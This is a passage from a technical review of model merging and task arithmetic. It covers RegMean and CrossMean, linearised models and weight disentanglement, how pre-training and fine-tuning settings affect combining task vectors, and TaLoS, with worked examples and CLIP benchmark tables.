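With the identity, the first bracket is T, so the formula averages the task vectors, and λ scales the average. With the TIES mask, the formula divides each entry of the sum by the number of task vectors that have the chosen sign there. Fisher merging gives each model more influence over the weights that matter most to its task.

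RegMean uses a small set of unlabelled inputs. The rows of X_t are the inputs that the layer receives in the model fine-tuned on task t. RegMean looks for one matrix that reproduces each fine-tuned layer's outputs on its own inputs, by minimising:

‖X_1Wᵀ − X_1W_1ᵀ‖² + … + ‖X_TWᵀ − X_TW_Tᵀ‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the linear system with A_t = B_t = X_tᵀX_t.

RegMean can resolve some conflicts that scaling the task vectors cannot. For example, a layer might have two weights and one output, with task 1's inputs all pointing along (1, 1) and task 2's along (1, −1). The task vectors are (0.4, 0) and (−0.4, 0), which cancel when added. Task 1 requires the output on (1, 1) to rise by 0.4, and task 2 requires the output on (1, −1) to fall by 0.4. These output changes are compatible, even though the task vectors change the first weight in opposite directions. RegMean's solution is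 (0, 0.4), which produces both output changes exactly by changing the second weight, which neither fine-tuning changed.

In a deep network, RegMean has a flaw. It measures X_t in the fine-tuned model, but in the merged model the layer receives different inputs, X̃_t, because the earlier layers have also been merged. An existing correction merges the layers in order and uses X̃_t on both sides of the equation. Its target is then the output that the fine-tuned layer would give on inputs it never receives. CrossMean keeps the fine-tuned model's real output as the target:

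‖X̃_1Wᵀ − X_1W_1ᵀ‖² + … + ‖X̃_TWᵀ − X_TW_Tᵀ‖²

The solution has A_t = X̃_tᵀX̃_t and B_t = X̃_tᵀX_t, so the two matrices now differ. In practice, Eliasof averages B_t over three versions of the target inputs, taken from the merged model, the fine-tuned model and the midpoint between their weights. With 256 unlabelled images per task, this gave the following accuracies on the eight tasks, in per cent:

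| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegMean | 80.4 | 84.0 | 89.1 |
| RegMean, merging layers in order | 82.5 | 85.2 | 89.8 |
| CrossMean | 84.4 | 86.7 | 90.8 |

None of the three has a λ to tune. The tests don't include TSV-Merge, which scored higher in the earlier table without using any images, though on different fine-tuned models. Iso-C doesn't fit the linear system, because it changes the singular values of the sum instead of weighting the models.

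CrossMean's advantage over RegMean depends on how far merging shifts the layers' inputs. Eliasof measures this shift with the cosine between X̃_tᵀX̃_t and X̃_tᵀX_t, which is 1 if the inputs have not shifted and can be computed before the merge. On ViT-B/32, the advantage was 12.5 points for a set of eight tasks with a cosine of 0.86, and 1.7 points for another set with a cosine of 0.95.

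## Weight disentanglement as the condition for task arithmetic

The methods in the previous section limit the damage from adding task vectors, but plain addition already works surprisingly well. Each layer of a network multiplies the previous layer's output by its weights, so two weight changes can interact in ways that testing each one alone would not show. The earliest explanation for why addition still works was that fine-tuning changes the weights too little for these interactions to matter.

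### The linear hypothesis

Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. The linearised model applies this to a network's weights. It takes the base model's output and adds a correction proportional to the change in each weight:

f_lin(x; θ0 + τ) = f(x; θ0) + τ · ∇f(x; θ0)

The gradient ∇f is fixed at its value for the base weights, so the output depends linearly on the weights, though it can still depend on the picture x in a complicated way. Adding two task vectors therefore changes the output by exactly the sum of the changes each would cause alone.

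Ordinary networks don't have this property. Suppose a tiny network multiplies an input of 1 by two weights in turn, both equal to 1 in the base model.

| Change to the weights | Network's output | Linearised model's output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| (0, 0.1) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 1.21 | 1.2 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 3 |

For small changes, the linearised model is nearly right. For large ones, it misses the interaction between the two weights.

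Training a linearised model depends on a single quantity, the neural tangent kernel:

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ0) · ∇f(x′; θ0)

A small training step that raises the output on x′ changes the output on x in proportion to k(x, x′), so the kernel measures how much learning from one input affects the output on another. The linear approximation is exact throughout training for an infinitely wide network, but for a real network it holds only if the weights stay close to their starting values.

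Several papers from 2022, including the one that introduced task arithmetic, suggested that fine-tuning a large pre-trained model stays within this linear range. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by putting ordinary CLIP task vectors into the linearised model. With one vector at a time, accuracy was much lower than in the ordinary network for every model size, so fine-tuning must have relied on effects that the linearised model leaves out. Those effects might help only on single tasks and not when vectors are added together, so the researchers also added all eight vectors to both versions, tuning λ separately for each. The table gives average accuracies in per cent. The last column, calculated from the others, is the linearised model's gain over the base divided by the ordinary network's gain.

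| Model | Base model | Sum in ordinary network | Same sum in linearised model | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.4 | 71.4 | 57.1 | 38% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2 | 75.5 | 65.0 | 48% |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.4 | 85.1 | 75.2 | 52% |

The linear part of the network accounts for at most about half of the benefit of addition, so the linear hypothesis can't be the whole explanation. The hypothesis fits larger models better. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest this is because a model with more weights needs to change each one less to fit the same examples. *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (2024) reports that linearisation also approximates attention modules better than it approximates the whole model.

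Subtracting a task vector was more effective in the linearised ViT-B/32, where it left 14.8% accuracy on the target task, compared with 24.0% in the ordinary network. The linearised model is less accurate on individual tasks, but it loses a smaller share of that accuracy when task vectors are added. Its normalised accuracy after addition was 81.9%, compared with 76.5% for the ordinary network, which suggests that its task vectors interfere less.

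### The formal condition

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues first wrote down what task arithmetic is supposed to achieve. Let D_t be the set of inputs for task t, and assume that no input belongs to two tasks. For an input x in D_t, the other tasks' vectors should make no difference:

f(x; θ0 + λ_1τ_1 + … + λ_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ0 + λ_tτ_t)

For an input that belongs to none of the tasks, the edited model should give the base model's output, f(x; θ0).

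They then defined weight disentanglement. A model has this property if its output splits into separate parts:

f(x; θ0 + λ_1τ_1 + … + λ_Tτ_T) = g_0(x) + g_1(x; λ_1τ_1) + … + g_T(x; λ_Tτ_T)

Each g_t must be zero outside D_t, and g_0 must be zero on every task's inputs.

The two definitions are equivalent. If the model is disentangled and x belongs to task t, every part except g_t is zero, so the output can't depend on any other task's vector. Conversely, if the other vectors don't affect the output, one can define g_t as f(x; θ0 + λ_tτ_t) on task t's inputs and zero elsewhere, and g_0 as the base model's output on all remaining inputs. The parts then add up to the edited model's output.

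Linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for disentanglement. It isn't necessary because each g_t can be any function of its own task vector. For example, suppose two models each have weights a and b, both zero in the base model. The digit vector is (1, 0) and the car vector is (0, 1).

| Model | Output on digits | Output on cars | Digit output with digit vector | Digit output with both vectors |
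|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disentangled but not linear | (1 + a)² | (1 + b)² | 4 | 4 |
| Linear but not disentangled | 1 + a + b | 1 + a + b | 2 | 3 |

In the second model, the effects of the two vectors add up perfectly, which is a problem because the car vector also affects the model's behavior on digits.

Disentanglement doesn't imply high accuracy either. If a task vector works badly on its own task, a disentangled model reproduces that bad performance faithfully.

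### Measuring disentanglement

No real model meets the condition exactly, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure how far a pair of tasks departs from it. The disentanglement error is:

ξ(λ_1, λ_2) = P_1 + P_2

P_1 is the share of task 1 inputs whose predicted label changes when the second scaled vector is added to a model that already contains the first. P_2 is the share of task 2 inputs whose predicted label changes when the first is added to a model that already contains the second. If adding the second vector changes the label of 10% of digits, and adding the first changes the label of 5% of traffic signs, the error is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. The error includes every changed label, even one that changes from wrong to right.

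The researchers calculated the error for 400 pairs of coefficients between −3 and 3, using 2,048 test images per task, and plotted the results as heat maps. For CLIP ViT-B/32, the error was low in a region around the base model and rose once both coefficients exceeded 1. This fits the earlier finding that the best λ is usually below 1. The low-error region was larger for bigger models, and larger still when they linearised the model. They also found a low-error region in a convolutional image network and in T5-base, which they tested on film-review sentiment and question answering.

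A low error very close to the base model is weak evidence of weight disentanglement, because the error is zero for any model when both coefficients are zero. The low-error region has to include coefficients that improve performance on the tasks. Heat maps for pairs of task vectors can also fail to show problems in larger sums, where small disturbances from many vectors may accumulate.

For linearised models, a formula gives the size of the disturbance. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, consider the squared change in the model's final activations on task t when someone adds another task's vector τ_j. Because the model is linear in its weights, the contribution of τ_t cancels, which leaves an average change of:

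λ_j² τ_jᵀG_tτ_j

G_t is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over task t's inputs, where J(x) holds the gradients of all the activations. In the earlier example of orthogonal vectors that interfere, task 2 had two pictures with gradients (1, 1) and (−1, 1), so G_2 is the identity matrix. Adding τ_1 = (1, 0) therefore causes an average squared change of 1 in the activations, even though the cosine between τ_1 and τ_2 is zero.

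The disturbance depends only on the added vector, its coefficient, the base model, and task t's inputs. One could therefore compute the matrix G_t once and share it instead of the data. But for a model with 100 million weights, G_t would have 10^16 entries, so any practical use requires an approximation.

### Fine-tuning the linearised model

Ordinary task vectors work poorly in a linearised model because they come from fine-tuning the ordinary network. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the linearised model itself. This nearly closed the gap in single-task accuracy in most cases, and the disentanglement error stayed as low as before.

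Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*. The table gives average accuracy over the eight tasks, in per cent. For negation, lower accuracy is better, and λ follows the 95% rule described earlier.

| Model | Addition, ordinary | Addition, linearised | Negation, ordinary | Negation, linearised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
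| ViT-B/32 | 71.4 | 76.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.5 | 81.3 | 19.2 | 11.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 85.1 | 88.5 | 18.0 | 7.9 |
| ViT-B/32, repeated | 70.3 | 74.7 | 25.1 | 11.5 |
| ViT-B/16, repeated | 75.4 | 79.0 | 20.3 | 9.3 |
| ViT-L/14, repeated | 84.1 | 86.2 | 18.1 | 8.4 |

Linearised fine-tuning improved both addition and negation for every model, especially negation. Its advantage in addition was smallest for the largest model, at 3.4 points in the original experiments and 2.1 in the repetition, which makes sense if large models already behave more linearly. Its advantage in negation shrank steadily as model size increased only in the repetition.

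A linearised model takes more computation than an ordinary one because each step also has to calculate how the result changes with the weights. Running it usually takes two or three times as long, and training it takes about twice the computation and memory. The edited model also has to run in linearised form, so the extra computation continues after training.

Linearised fine-tuning can also lower accuracy. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tried it on a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels instead of captions. Normalised accuracy after addition rose from 52.2% to 66.1%, but absolute accuracy fell from 54.9% to 41.8%. The vectors interfered less, but the merged model was worse because the linearised model had learned each task much less well.

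### Localised eigenfunctions

Since a linearised model isn't automatically disentangled, something about CLIP's kernel must keep the tasks apart. After linearised fine-tuning on examples x_1 to x_n, the model's output on any input x is:

f_lin(x) = f(x; θ0) + β_1k(x_1, x) + … + β_nk(x_n, x)

Training determines the numbers β. If the kernel is zero between every training picture of a digit and every picture of a car, training on digits doesn't change the output on cars.

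Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues express this through the kernel's eigenfunctions, the basic patterns over inputs from which a linearised model builds whatever it learns. Consider two pictures of digits and two of cars, with these kernel values:

| | Digit 1 | Digit 2 | Car 1 | Car 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Digit 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Car 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Car 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

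The eigenvectors of this matrix are (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, −1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, −1), up to scaling. Each is localised, meaning it is zero on one of the two tasks. Any function of the digits is a combination of the first two and so has no effect on cars. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues prove more generally that a kernel supports task arithmetic if each task uses only eigenfunctions that are zero outside its own inputs.

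To look for such patterns in CLIP ViT-B/32, they estimated eigenfunctions from 200 random training pictures per dataset. In one test, they used the kernel of a model trained on aerial scenes, with cars as the control task. The sum of the squared eigenfunction values at each picture was much higher for aerial scenes than for cars. Other pairs of tasks gave similar results.

This supports the explanation but does not prove it. One would expect a kernel to link aerial scenes to each other more strongly than to cars, and even a randomly initialised network showed some localisation, though much less. The finding also concerns the linearised model, which accounts for only part of the behaviour of ordinary task vectors.

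Localisation isn't always necessary either, because eigenfunctions that extend into another task's inputs may cancel each other there. It is necessary if the eigenfunctions that are non-zero on a task's inputs are linearly independent there, because then they can't cancel. For example, if the inputs are spread evenly around a ring, the eigenfunctions of an untrained, fully connected network are waves that extend all the way round. These waves are linearly independent on every arc, so the network can't do task arithmetic with tasks on separate arcs.

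### Starting from random weights

If pre-training causes disentanglement, adding task vectors should fail in networks that were not pre-trained. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the eight-task experiment using networks with the same architecture as CLIP's image encoders but random starting weights. For each network size, all eight fine-tuned models started from the same random weights. The table shows average accuracies in per cent.

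| Fine-tuning and model | Single-task models | Sum of eight vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ViT-B/32 | 48.5 | 5.5 |
| Ordinary, ViT-B/16 | 40.6 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary, ViT-L/14 | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| Linearised, ViT-B/32 | 27.8 | 3.8 |
| Linearised, ViT-B/16 | 24.7 | 4.0 |
| Linearised, ViT-L/14 | 24.8 | 6.1 |

Guessing would give about 5%, so addition failed completely. The smaller networks had learned a fair amount about the individual tasks, so a lack of skills to combine doesn't fully explain the failure. The result for the ordinary ViT-L/14 is less informative because its single-task accuracy was only 18%.

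The failure most likely happens because each vector changes the outputs on all the other tasks. In ordinary networks, it could also come from the length of the vectors, since a network trained from scratch moves much further from its starting weights than a fine-tuned one. But in linearised networks the vectors' effects add up exactly at any length, and the sum was still no better than guessing, so length is unlikely to be the cause. The linearised result is also the clearest evidence that linearity alone isn't enough for task arithmetic.

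How pre-training prevents this is an open question. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, asks which aspects of the training objective and of large, diverse data produce the separation, and whether one could design pre-training to increase it.

### Does disentanglement explain anything?

Because disentanglement and the task arithmetic property are equivalent, using one to explain the other risks circularity. Saying that addition works because the model is disentangled amounts to saying that the vectors don't interfere because they don't interfere. Liu and colleagues make this objection, arguing that disentanglement describes the desired outcome but leaves its cause unknown.

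The concept has still been useful because it separates interference from both linearity and single-task accuracy, and gives researchers something to measure. But it doesn't let them predict from a base model whether addition will work. That would require identifying a property of the base model or the task vectors that produces disentanglement.

Liu and colleagues propose task-feature specialisation, meaning the base model uses different internal features for different tasks. In their definition, each column w_k of a layer's weight matrix extracts one feature from the layer's input. A feature belongs to task t if changing its value affects the model's output on task t's inputs. The model is specialised if no feature belongs to two tasks.

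In a linearised model, disentanglement comes down to the condition given earlier, that τ_j · ∇f(x; θ0) is zero for every input x of task t. Their proof splits this product into one term per feature:

(change that task j makes to w_k) · (gradient of the output on x with respect to w_k)

If feature k belongs to task j, it doesn't belong to task t, so the gradient is zero. If it doesn't belong to task j, training on task j doesn't change w_k. The term is zero in both cases, so there is no interference.

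The next table applies this to three features, each with a single weight, when someone adds the car vector and then runs the model on a digit.

| Feature | Used for | Change from learning cars | Gradient on the digit | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen strokes | digits | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wheels | cars | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Edges | both | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

The first two features cause no interference, as the theorem predicts. The third violates the assumption, and adding the car vector changes the output on the digit by 0.08.

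Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real models rarely meet this assumption, because different tasks often share features. The theorem also requires the network to behave linearly during fine-tuning, and the 2023 test showed that CLIP doesn't. In a non-linear network, fine-tuning on cars could make the model use a feature for cars that the base model had used only for digits. The theorem therefore explains an ideal case. The success of the task-specific masks described earlier suggests that real models may approximate it, but those masks concern the changes made by fine-tuning and don't directly show which features the base model uses.

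Since specialisation is hard to observe, Liu and colleagues look for a geometric sign of it. They show that, under further assumptions about the layer's inputs, specialisation makes the columns for different tasks orthogonal. In CLIP ViT-B/16, the angles between columns cluster sharply around 90°. Liu and colleagues argue that observing orthogonality should make us more confident that a well-trained model is specialised, though they don't consider orthogonality a cause of disentanglement.

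This evidence is weak for the same reason that a near-zero cosine between task vectors is. Two columns of 768 random numbers typically form an angle within about two degrees of 90°, so a randomly initialised layer would show a similar cluster. By Bayes' theorem, if specialisation always produces orthogonality, the probability of specialisation after observing orthogonality is the prior probability divided by the share of networks with orthogonal columns. With a prior of 10% and orthogonality in 95% of networks, the probability rises only to 10.5%.

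A more direct test would measure how strongly each task's outputs depend on each feature, then check whether tasks that share fewer features interfere less. Liu and colleagues instead focus on the task vectors and use their theory to motivate OrthoReg, a training method that makes the columns of each weight update more orthogonal.

### Which kinds of pre-training produce disentanglement

CLIP learns from pictures with captions, so the captions might cause its weight disentanglement. In *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models*, Hazimeh, Favero and Frossard (2024) tested image models trained in other ways. The supervised models learned to predict ImageNet labels, using either about 1 million or 14 million pictures. MAE learned to fill in hidden parts of a picture, and DINO learned to produce matching outputs for different views of the same picture. The tests also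 included CLIP image encoders without the text encoder.

All these models need a new output layer for each task. Hazimeh and colleagues first trained this layer with the encoder frozen, which is called linear probing. They then froze the output layer and fine-tuned the encoder. To test a merged model, they added the task vectors to the encoder and attached the output layer for the task being tested.

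For pairs of tasks, every kind of ViT-B/16 had a region of low disentanglement error around the base model. The region was smaller for MAE and DINO than for the supervised models, and CLIP had the lowest errors. Hazimeh and colleagues conclude that disentanglement is a general consequence of pre-training.

The results of adding all eight vectors support this conclusion less strongly. The table shows average accuracies in per cent. The last column is calculated by dividing the gain of addition over probing by the gain of separate fine-tuning over probing.

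| Pre-training and model | Probing only | Addition | Separate fine-tuned models | Best λ | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1 million pictures, ViT-B/16 | 72.1 | 73.8 | 90.0 | 0.05 | 9% |
| Supervised, 14 million pictures, ViT-B/16 | 80.7 | 81.7 | 91.7 | 0.05 | 9% |
| MAE, 1 million pictures, ViT-B/16 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 84.5 | 0.05 | 1% |
| DINO, 1 million pictures, ViT-B/16 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 90.6 | 0 | 0% |
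| CLIP, 400 million pairs, ViT-B/16 | 86.3 | 89.8 | 92.9 | 0.10 | 53% |
| CLIP, 2 billion pairs, ViT-B/16 | 86.0 | 89.6 | 92.6 | 0.15 | 55% |
| Supervised, 14 million pictures, ViT-L/16 | 80.3 | 83.4 | 92.2 | 0.05 | 26% |
| CLIP, 2 billion pairs, ViT-L/14 | 90.8 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 0.15 | 36% |

DINO reached a normalised accuracy of 90.9% without addition. Its best λ was zero, so the tested model contained no task vectors and the accuracy came entirely from the output layers. MAE and the supervised ViT-B/16 models gained at most 1.7 points from addition. The search moved in steps of 0.05, so a finer one might have found slightly larger gains at very small coefficients.

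Only the CLIP versions of ViT-B/16 kept about half of the possible gain. CLIP trained on captions but also on far more pictures, so this result doesn't show that the captions are responsible. The supervised, MAE and DINO models can be compared more fairly because each trained on the same 1 million pictures, and the supervised model did best. Training the supervised model on 14 million pictures instead of 1 million didn't change its share of the gain, but the larger supervised model kept almost three times as much.

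Probing is also a strong alternative to task arithmetic. With a CLIP ViT-B/16 pretrained on 2 billion image-text pairs, probing reached 86.0%, while plain addition in the usual setting, with a frozen output layer built from class names, reached 72.4%. But probing needs labelled examples for each task, and its output layers work only for the classes they were trained on.

Training the encoder together with a randomly initialized output layer made addition much worse. Accuracy after addition fell from 81.7% to 55.5% for the supervised model trained on 14 million images, and from 89.6% to 47.0% for the CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on 2 billion image-text pairs, although the separately fine-tuned models were almost as good as before. Pairs of tasks still had low disentanglement error near the base model. Most models other than MAE did well with two or three tasks, but accuracy dropped as Hazimeh and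 colleagues added more. How a base model is fine-tuned can therefore determine whether its task vectors combine well.

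## How fine-tuning decides whether task vectors combine

Two models fine-tuned from the same base model on the same data can be equally accurate and still yield task vectors that combine very differently. The number of training steps, the choice of which weights to train, and the learning rate η, which sets the size of each step, all affect how the vectors combine.

### Task vectors as gradients

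In the simplest kind of fine-tuning, full-batch gradient descent, every step uses the gradient of the loss over the whole dataset. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, show that adding task vectors from such training approximates joint training. After one step on task t, the task vector is the gradient times −η:

τ_t = −η∇L_t(θ0)

Adding T of these vectors with coefficient λ gives:

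θ0 + λ(τ_1 + … + τ_T) = θ0 − λη(∇L_1(θ0) + … + ∇L_T(θ0))

The right-hand side is one step of joint training on the sum of the losses, with learning rate λη. Subtracting a one-step task vector is one step of gradient ascent with learning rate λη.

After the first step, the match is only approximate. Suppose a model has a single weight, starting at θ0 = 0, and two tasks with losses ½(θ − 1)² and 1.5(θ − 0.5)². Let η = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, so joint training uses a learning rate of 0.05. The table shows the weight each method reaches and the sum of the two losses at that weight.

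| Steps | Weight, addition | Weight, joint training | Loss, addition | Loss, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.594 | 0.594 |
| 2 | 0.2225 | 0.225 | 0.418 | 0.414 |
| 10 | 0.569 | 0.558 | 0.100 | 0.103 |
| no limit | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.094 |

The methods part at the second step because each separate run computes its gradient at its own weights, 0.1 for task 1 and 0.15 for task 2, while joint training computes both gradients at 0.125. How much this matters depends on the curvature H_t, which determines how fast the gradient changes as the weight moves. After two steps, the difference between addition and joint training is:

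−λη²(H_1r_1 + … + H_Tr_T), where r_t = λ(∇L_1 + … + ∇L_T) − ∇L_t

The mismatch r_t compares the scaled joint gradient with task t's own gradient, both at the base weights.

| | Gradient at θ0 | Curvature H_t | Mismatch r_t | H_t r_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | −1 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Task 2 | −1.5 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The last column adds up to 0.5, so the difference is −0.5 × 0.01 × 0.5 = −0.0025, as in the first table. The theorem printed in the paper gives the difference as +η² times this sum, or +0.005 here, which has the wrong sign and leaves out λ. The last line of the proof in the appendix has the correct sign and includes λ, but Crisostomi, a co-author, repeats the error in *Model Merging*. For longer training, the difference also includes similar terms from later steps and terms of order η³ and higher.

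The formula also gives a reason to avoid high learning rates. Doubling η to 0.2 and halving λ to 0.25 leaves λη, and therefore joint training, unchanged. But addition then reaches only 0.195 after two steps, so the gap between the two grows from 0.0025 to 0.03.

With enough steps, the separate runs end at their own minima, 1 and 0.5, and addition with λ = 0.5 gives 0.75. The loss there is higher than after ten steps, so longer fine-tuning has made the merged model worse. Lowering λ to 0.42 would fix the problem completely in this example, but in a network with millions of weights, a single λ can't correct every weight.

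Another solution is to merge more often. If participants merged after every training step and continued from the merged weights, this would be identical to joint training. An earlier method from the same group alternates short periods of fine-tuning with merging. Zhou and colleagues report that, for a fixed amount of fine-tuning, merging more often consistently improved the merged model. But participants have to coordinate their training, so this doesn't help people combining finished models from the internet.

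### Where the gradient account is weak

The theorem assumes full-batch gradient descent, in which an epoch (one pass through the data) is a single step. Most fine-tuning uses smaller batches. With 60,000 training pictures and batches of 128, an epoch is 469 steps, each using a noisy estimate of the gradient. The exact result therefore doesn't cover a task vector from one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning.

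Adam, a common optimiser for transformers, doesn't follow the theory even on the first step. It divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so its first step changes every weight by about η, whatever the gradient's size. Suppose task 1's gradient for a weight is −0.1 and task 2's is +1. Joint gradient descent lowers the weight, because the gradients add up to +0.9. Separate first steps with Adam change it by about +η and −η, which cancel when added. Extending the theorem to Adam and to small batches is an open problem, according to Crisostomi.

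The theory is also of little use for understanding long training. Zhou and colleagues derive an upper bound on the η² term for feed-forward networks, which don't include transformers. Other things being equal, the bound for k steps grows with k(k − 1)/2, so it is about two million times as large at 2,000 steps as at two.

### How long and how fast to train

On seven image tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that models fine-tuned for one epoch merged about as well as models trained until they stopped improving. This may be because the first epoch sets the direction of the task vector. That epoch accounted for the largest share of the total gradient size, and the gradients of the first five epochs had cosine similarities above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient.

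Crisostomi reports lower figures for whole task vectors. The cosine between the vector after one epoch and the vector after k epochs was above 0.8 for k = 2 and stayed above 0.6 up to k = 10. These cosines are high partly because the later vector includes the first epoch's movement. If that movement were twice as long as each later epoch's, and all the movements were at right angles to one another, the cosine would be 0.89 after two epochs and 0.55 after ten. A cosine of 0.6 is an angle of 53°, so the vector can still turn a long way after the first epoch.

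*From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) gives stronger evidence for stopping early. It varied the number of training steps for the usual image tasks, and every merging method tested except simple averaging did better with fewer than the standard 2,000 steps. Trends were similar for T5 on seven text tasks. Training length often mattered more than the choice of merging method, although the matrix methods Iso-C and TSV-Merge were slightly more robust to longer training, each losing 2.4% between 256 and 2,048 steps in one comparison.

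Simple averaging may be an exception because its coefficient is fixed at 1/T, which is usually too small. Longer training partly compensates by lengthening the task vectors. A method with a tuned λ gains nothing from longer vectors, so if its merged model gets worse with longer training, the vectors' directions have probably become less suitable for merging.

The evidence on learning rates is less clear. In tests in *CABS+*, the merged model's score rose with the learning rate and then fell. At the very low rate of 10⁻⁶, the score was 79.15%, and 85.3% of the weights selected for different tasks overlapped. *CABS+* attributes the low score to this overlap, but the models may also have learned too little at that rate. The paper attributes the later decline, which began at 5 × 10⁻⁵, to the vectors becoming too specialised.

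*How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025) mostly merges models trained on the same task. In its fine-tuning test, merging improved accuracy four times as much at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ as at 10⁻⁶. But the models trained at 10⁻⁴ were the worst individually, and the best merged model came from a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. The high rate lowered the accuracy of individual models more than that of merged ones. The result may not apply to models trained on different tasks, where the vectors have less in common and averaging does more than smooth out differences between runs.

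Both papers favour a moderate learning rate, but neither figure is a safe default for another model or optimiser. Anyone who fine-tunes models for merging should save several checkpoints and test the merged model, because the checkpoint that is most accurate on its own task may not be the best one to merge.

### Models trained with different settings

People who share fine-tuned models often use different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of steps. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, derive an upper bound on the merged model's error that allows the batch size and the number of steps to vary between tasks. One part of the bound concerns stability, meaning how little the merged model changes if someone replaces one training example. It is proportional to:

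η² × Σ_t λ_tK_t(σ_t² + 3b_tζ_t²)/n_t

For task t, K_t is the number of training steps, b_t the batch size and n_t the number of training examples. σ_t² measures the noise in the gradients, and ζ_t² limits how far the task's gradient can be from the average gradient over all tasks.

By this formula, the risk is highest when a model is trained for a long time on a small dataset. A model trained for 4,000 steps on 2,000 examples has K/n = 2, while one trained for 1,000 steps on 50,000 examples has K/n = 0.02. If the other quantities are equal, the first model contributes a hundred times as much to the error bound.

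The rest of the bound covers how well the merged model fits the training data. Li and colleagues argue that this fit improves with more steps while stability gets worse, so the merged model should do best at some intermediate number of steps. A larger batch reduces noise but increases the stability term.

The derivation doesn't fully support this argument. It sets the learning rate η to √(T/K), where K is the average number of steps. If every task has the same number of steps, η²K equals T, so the stability term doesn't grow with K. The bound can still get worse with long training, but because a term in its other part grows with K.

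The framework also requires coefficients that are non-negative and add up to 1. That covers simple averaging but not adding eight vectors with λ = 0.3, where the coefficients add up to 2.4. Li and colleagues also claim to explain why DARE helps, but their proof doesn't apply to it. The proof relies on removing entries whose sign conflicts with the other tasks, whereas DARE removes entries at random and enlarges the rest.

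Tests of the predictions covered 20 image tasks with three sizes of ResNet, a convolutional image network, and eight tasks with CLIP. The results for each ResNet setting are averages over 15 random groups of tasks. As training increased from 1,000 to 4,000 steps, the merged model's loss rose steadily for some ResNets and fell steadily for others.

They count this as support, since each network could have a different best number of steps. But the theory allows the loss to rise, fall, or fall and then rise, so it is hard to refute with such a test. A stronger test would be to predict the best number of steps for a network before merging any models. For now, the framework is more useful for identifying which settings to check than for calculating their best values.

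### Training the weights that matter least

Another alternative to stopping early is to restrict which weights fine-tuning changes. Enforcing the no-interference condition given earlier, that τ_j · ∇f(x; θ0) is zero on every other task's inputs, would require data from all those tasks. Iurada and colleagues avoid needing that data by training only weights that have little effect on the outputs for any task, a method they call TaLoS.

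They measured each weight's sensitivity with the diagonal Fisher information. To check whether the same weights are insensitive for different tasks, they used one task's data to find the least sensitive 10% of weights and set those weights to zero. The base model kept its accuracy on the other tasks too. Someone with data from only one task can therefore find weights that are probably safe to change.

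TaLoS ranks the weights over several rounds and then creates a mask c, with a 1 for each weight to train and a 0 for each weight to freeze. Every training step multiplies the gradient by the mask, entry by entry:

θ ← θ − η(c ⊙ ∇L)

The best masks trained only 1–10% of the weights. These weights have little effect on the new task as well, so the model has to learn by changing many of them together. Suppose changing one weight raises the right output by 0.003. A thousand such changes, all chosen to help, raise it by 3. On another task's input, each of the same changes might raise or lower the output by 0.003 at random, which typically adds up to about 0.1.

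Training only the insensitive weights may also keep the network closer to linear. The loss is nearly flat with respect to these weights, so the gradient changes less during training. In this way, TaLoS aims for the benefits of linearised fine-tuning without its extra computation.

The table shows results for the eight CLIP tasks. Accuracies are in per cent, and lower is better for negation. In the fourth column, dividing the merged accuracy by the normalised accuracy gives a rough estimate of how accurate the separate models were.

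| Model and fine-tuning | Sum of eight vectors | Normalised | Separate models (estimate) | Target after negation | Seconds per step | Memory (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, ordinary | 71.3 | 76.9 | 93 | 24.0 | 0.37 | 6.5 |
| ViT-B/32, linearised | 76.7 | 85.9 | 89 | 11.2 | 0.70 | 10.2 |
| ViT-B/32, TaLoS | 79.7 | 90.7 | 88 | 11.0 | 0.16 | 4.7 |
| ViT-L/14, ordinary | 86.1 | 90.1 | 96 | 20.6 | 1.23 | 18.6 |
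| ViT-L/14, linearised | 88.3 | 93.0 | 95 | 10.9 | 1.65 | 21.3 |
| ViT-L/14, TaLoS | 88.4 | 95.2 | 93 | 10.7 | 0.33 | 7.8 |

For ViT-B/32, TaLoS raised accuracy after addition by 8.4 points over ordinary fine-tuning and more than halved the accuracy that remained on the target task after negation. On the larger model, it did about as well as linearised fine-tuning in both tests, and each training step took a fifth of the time.

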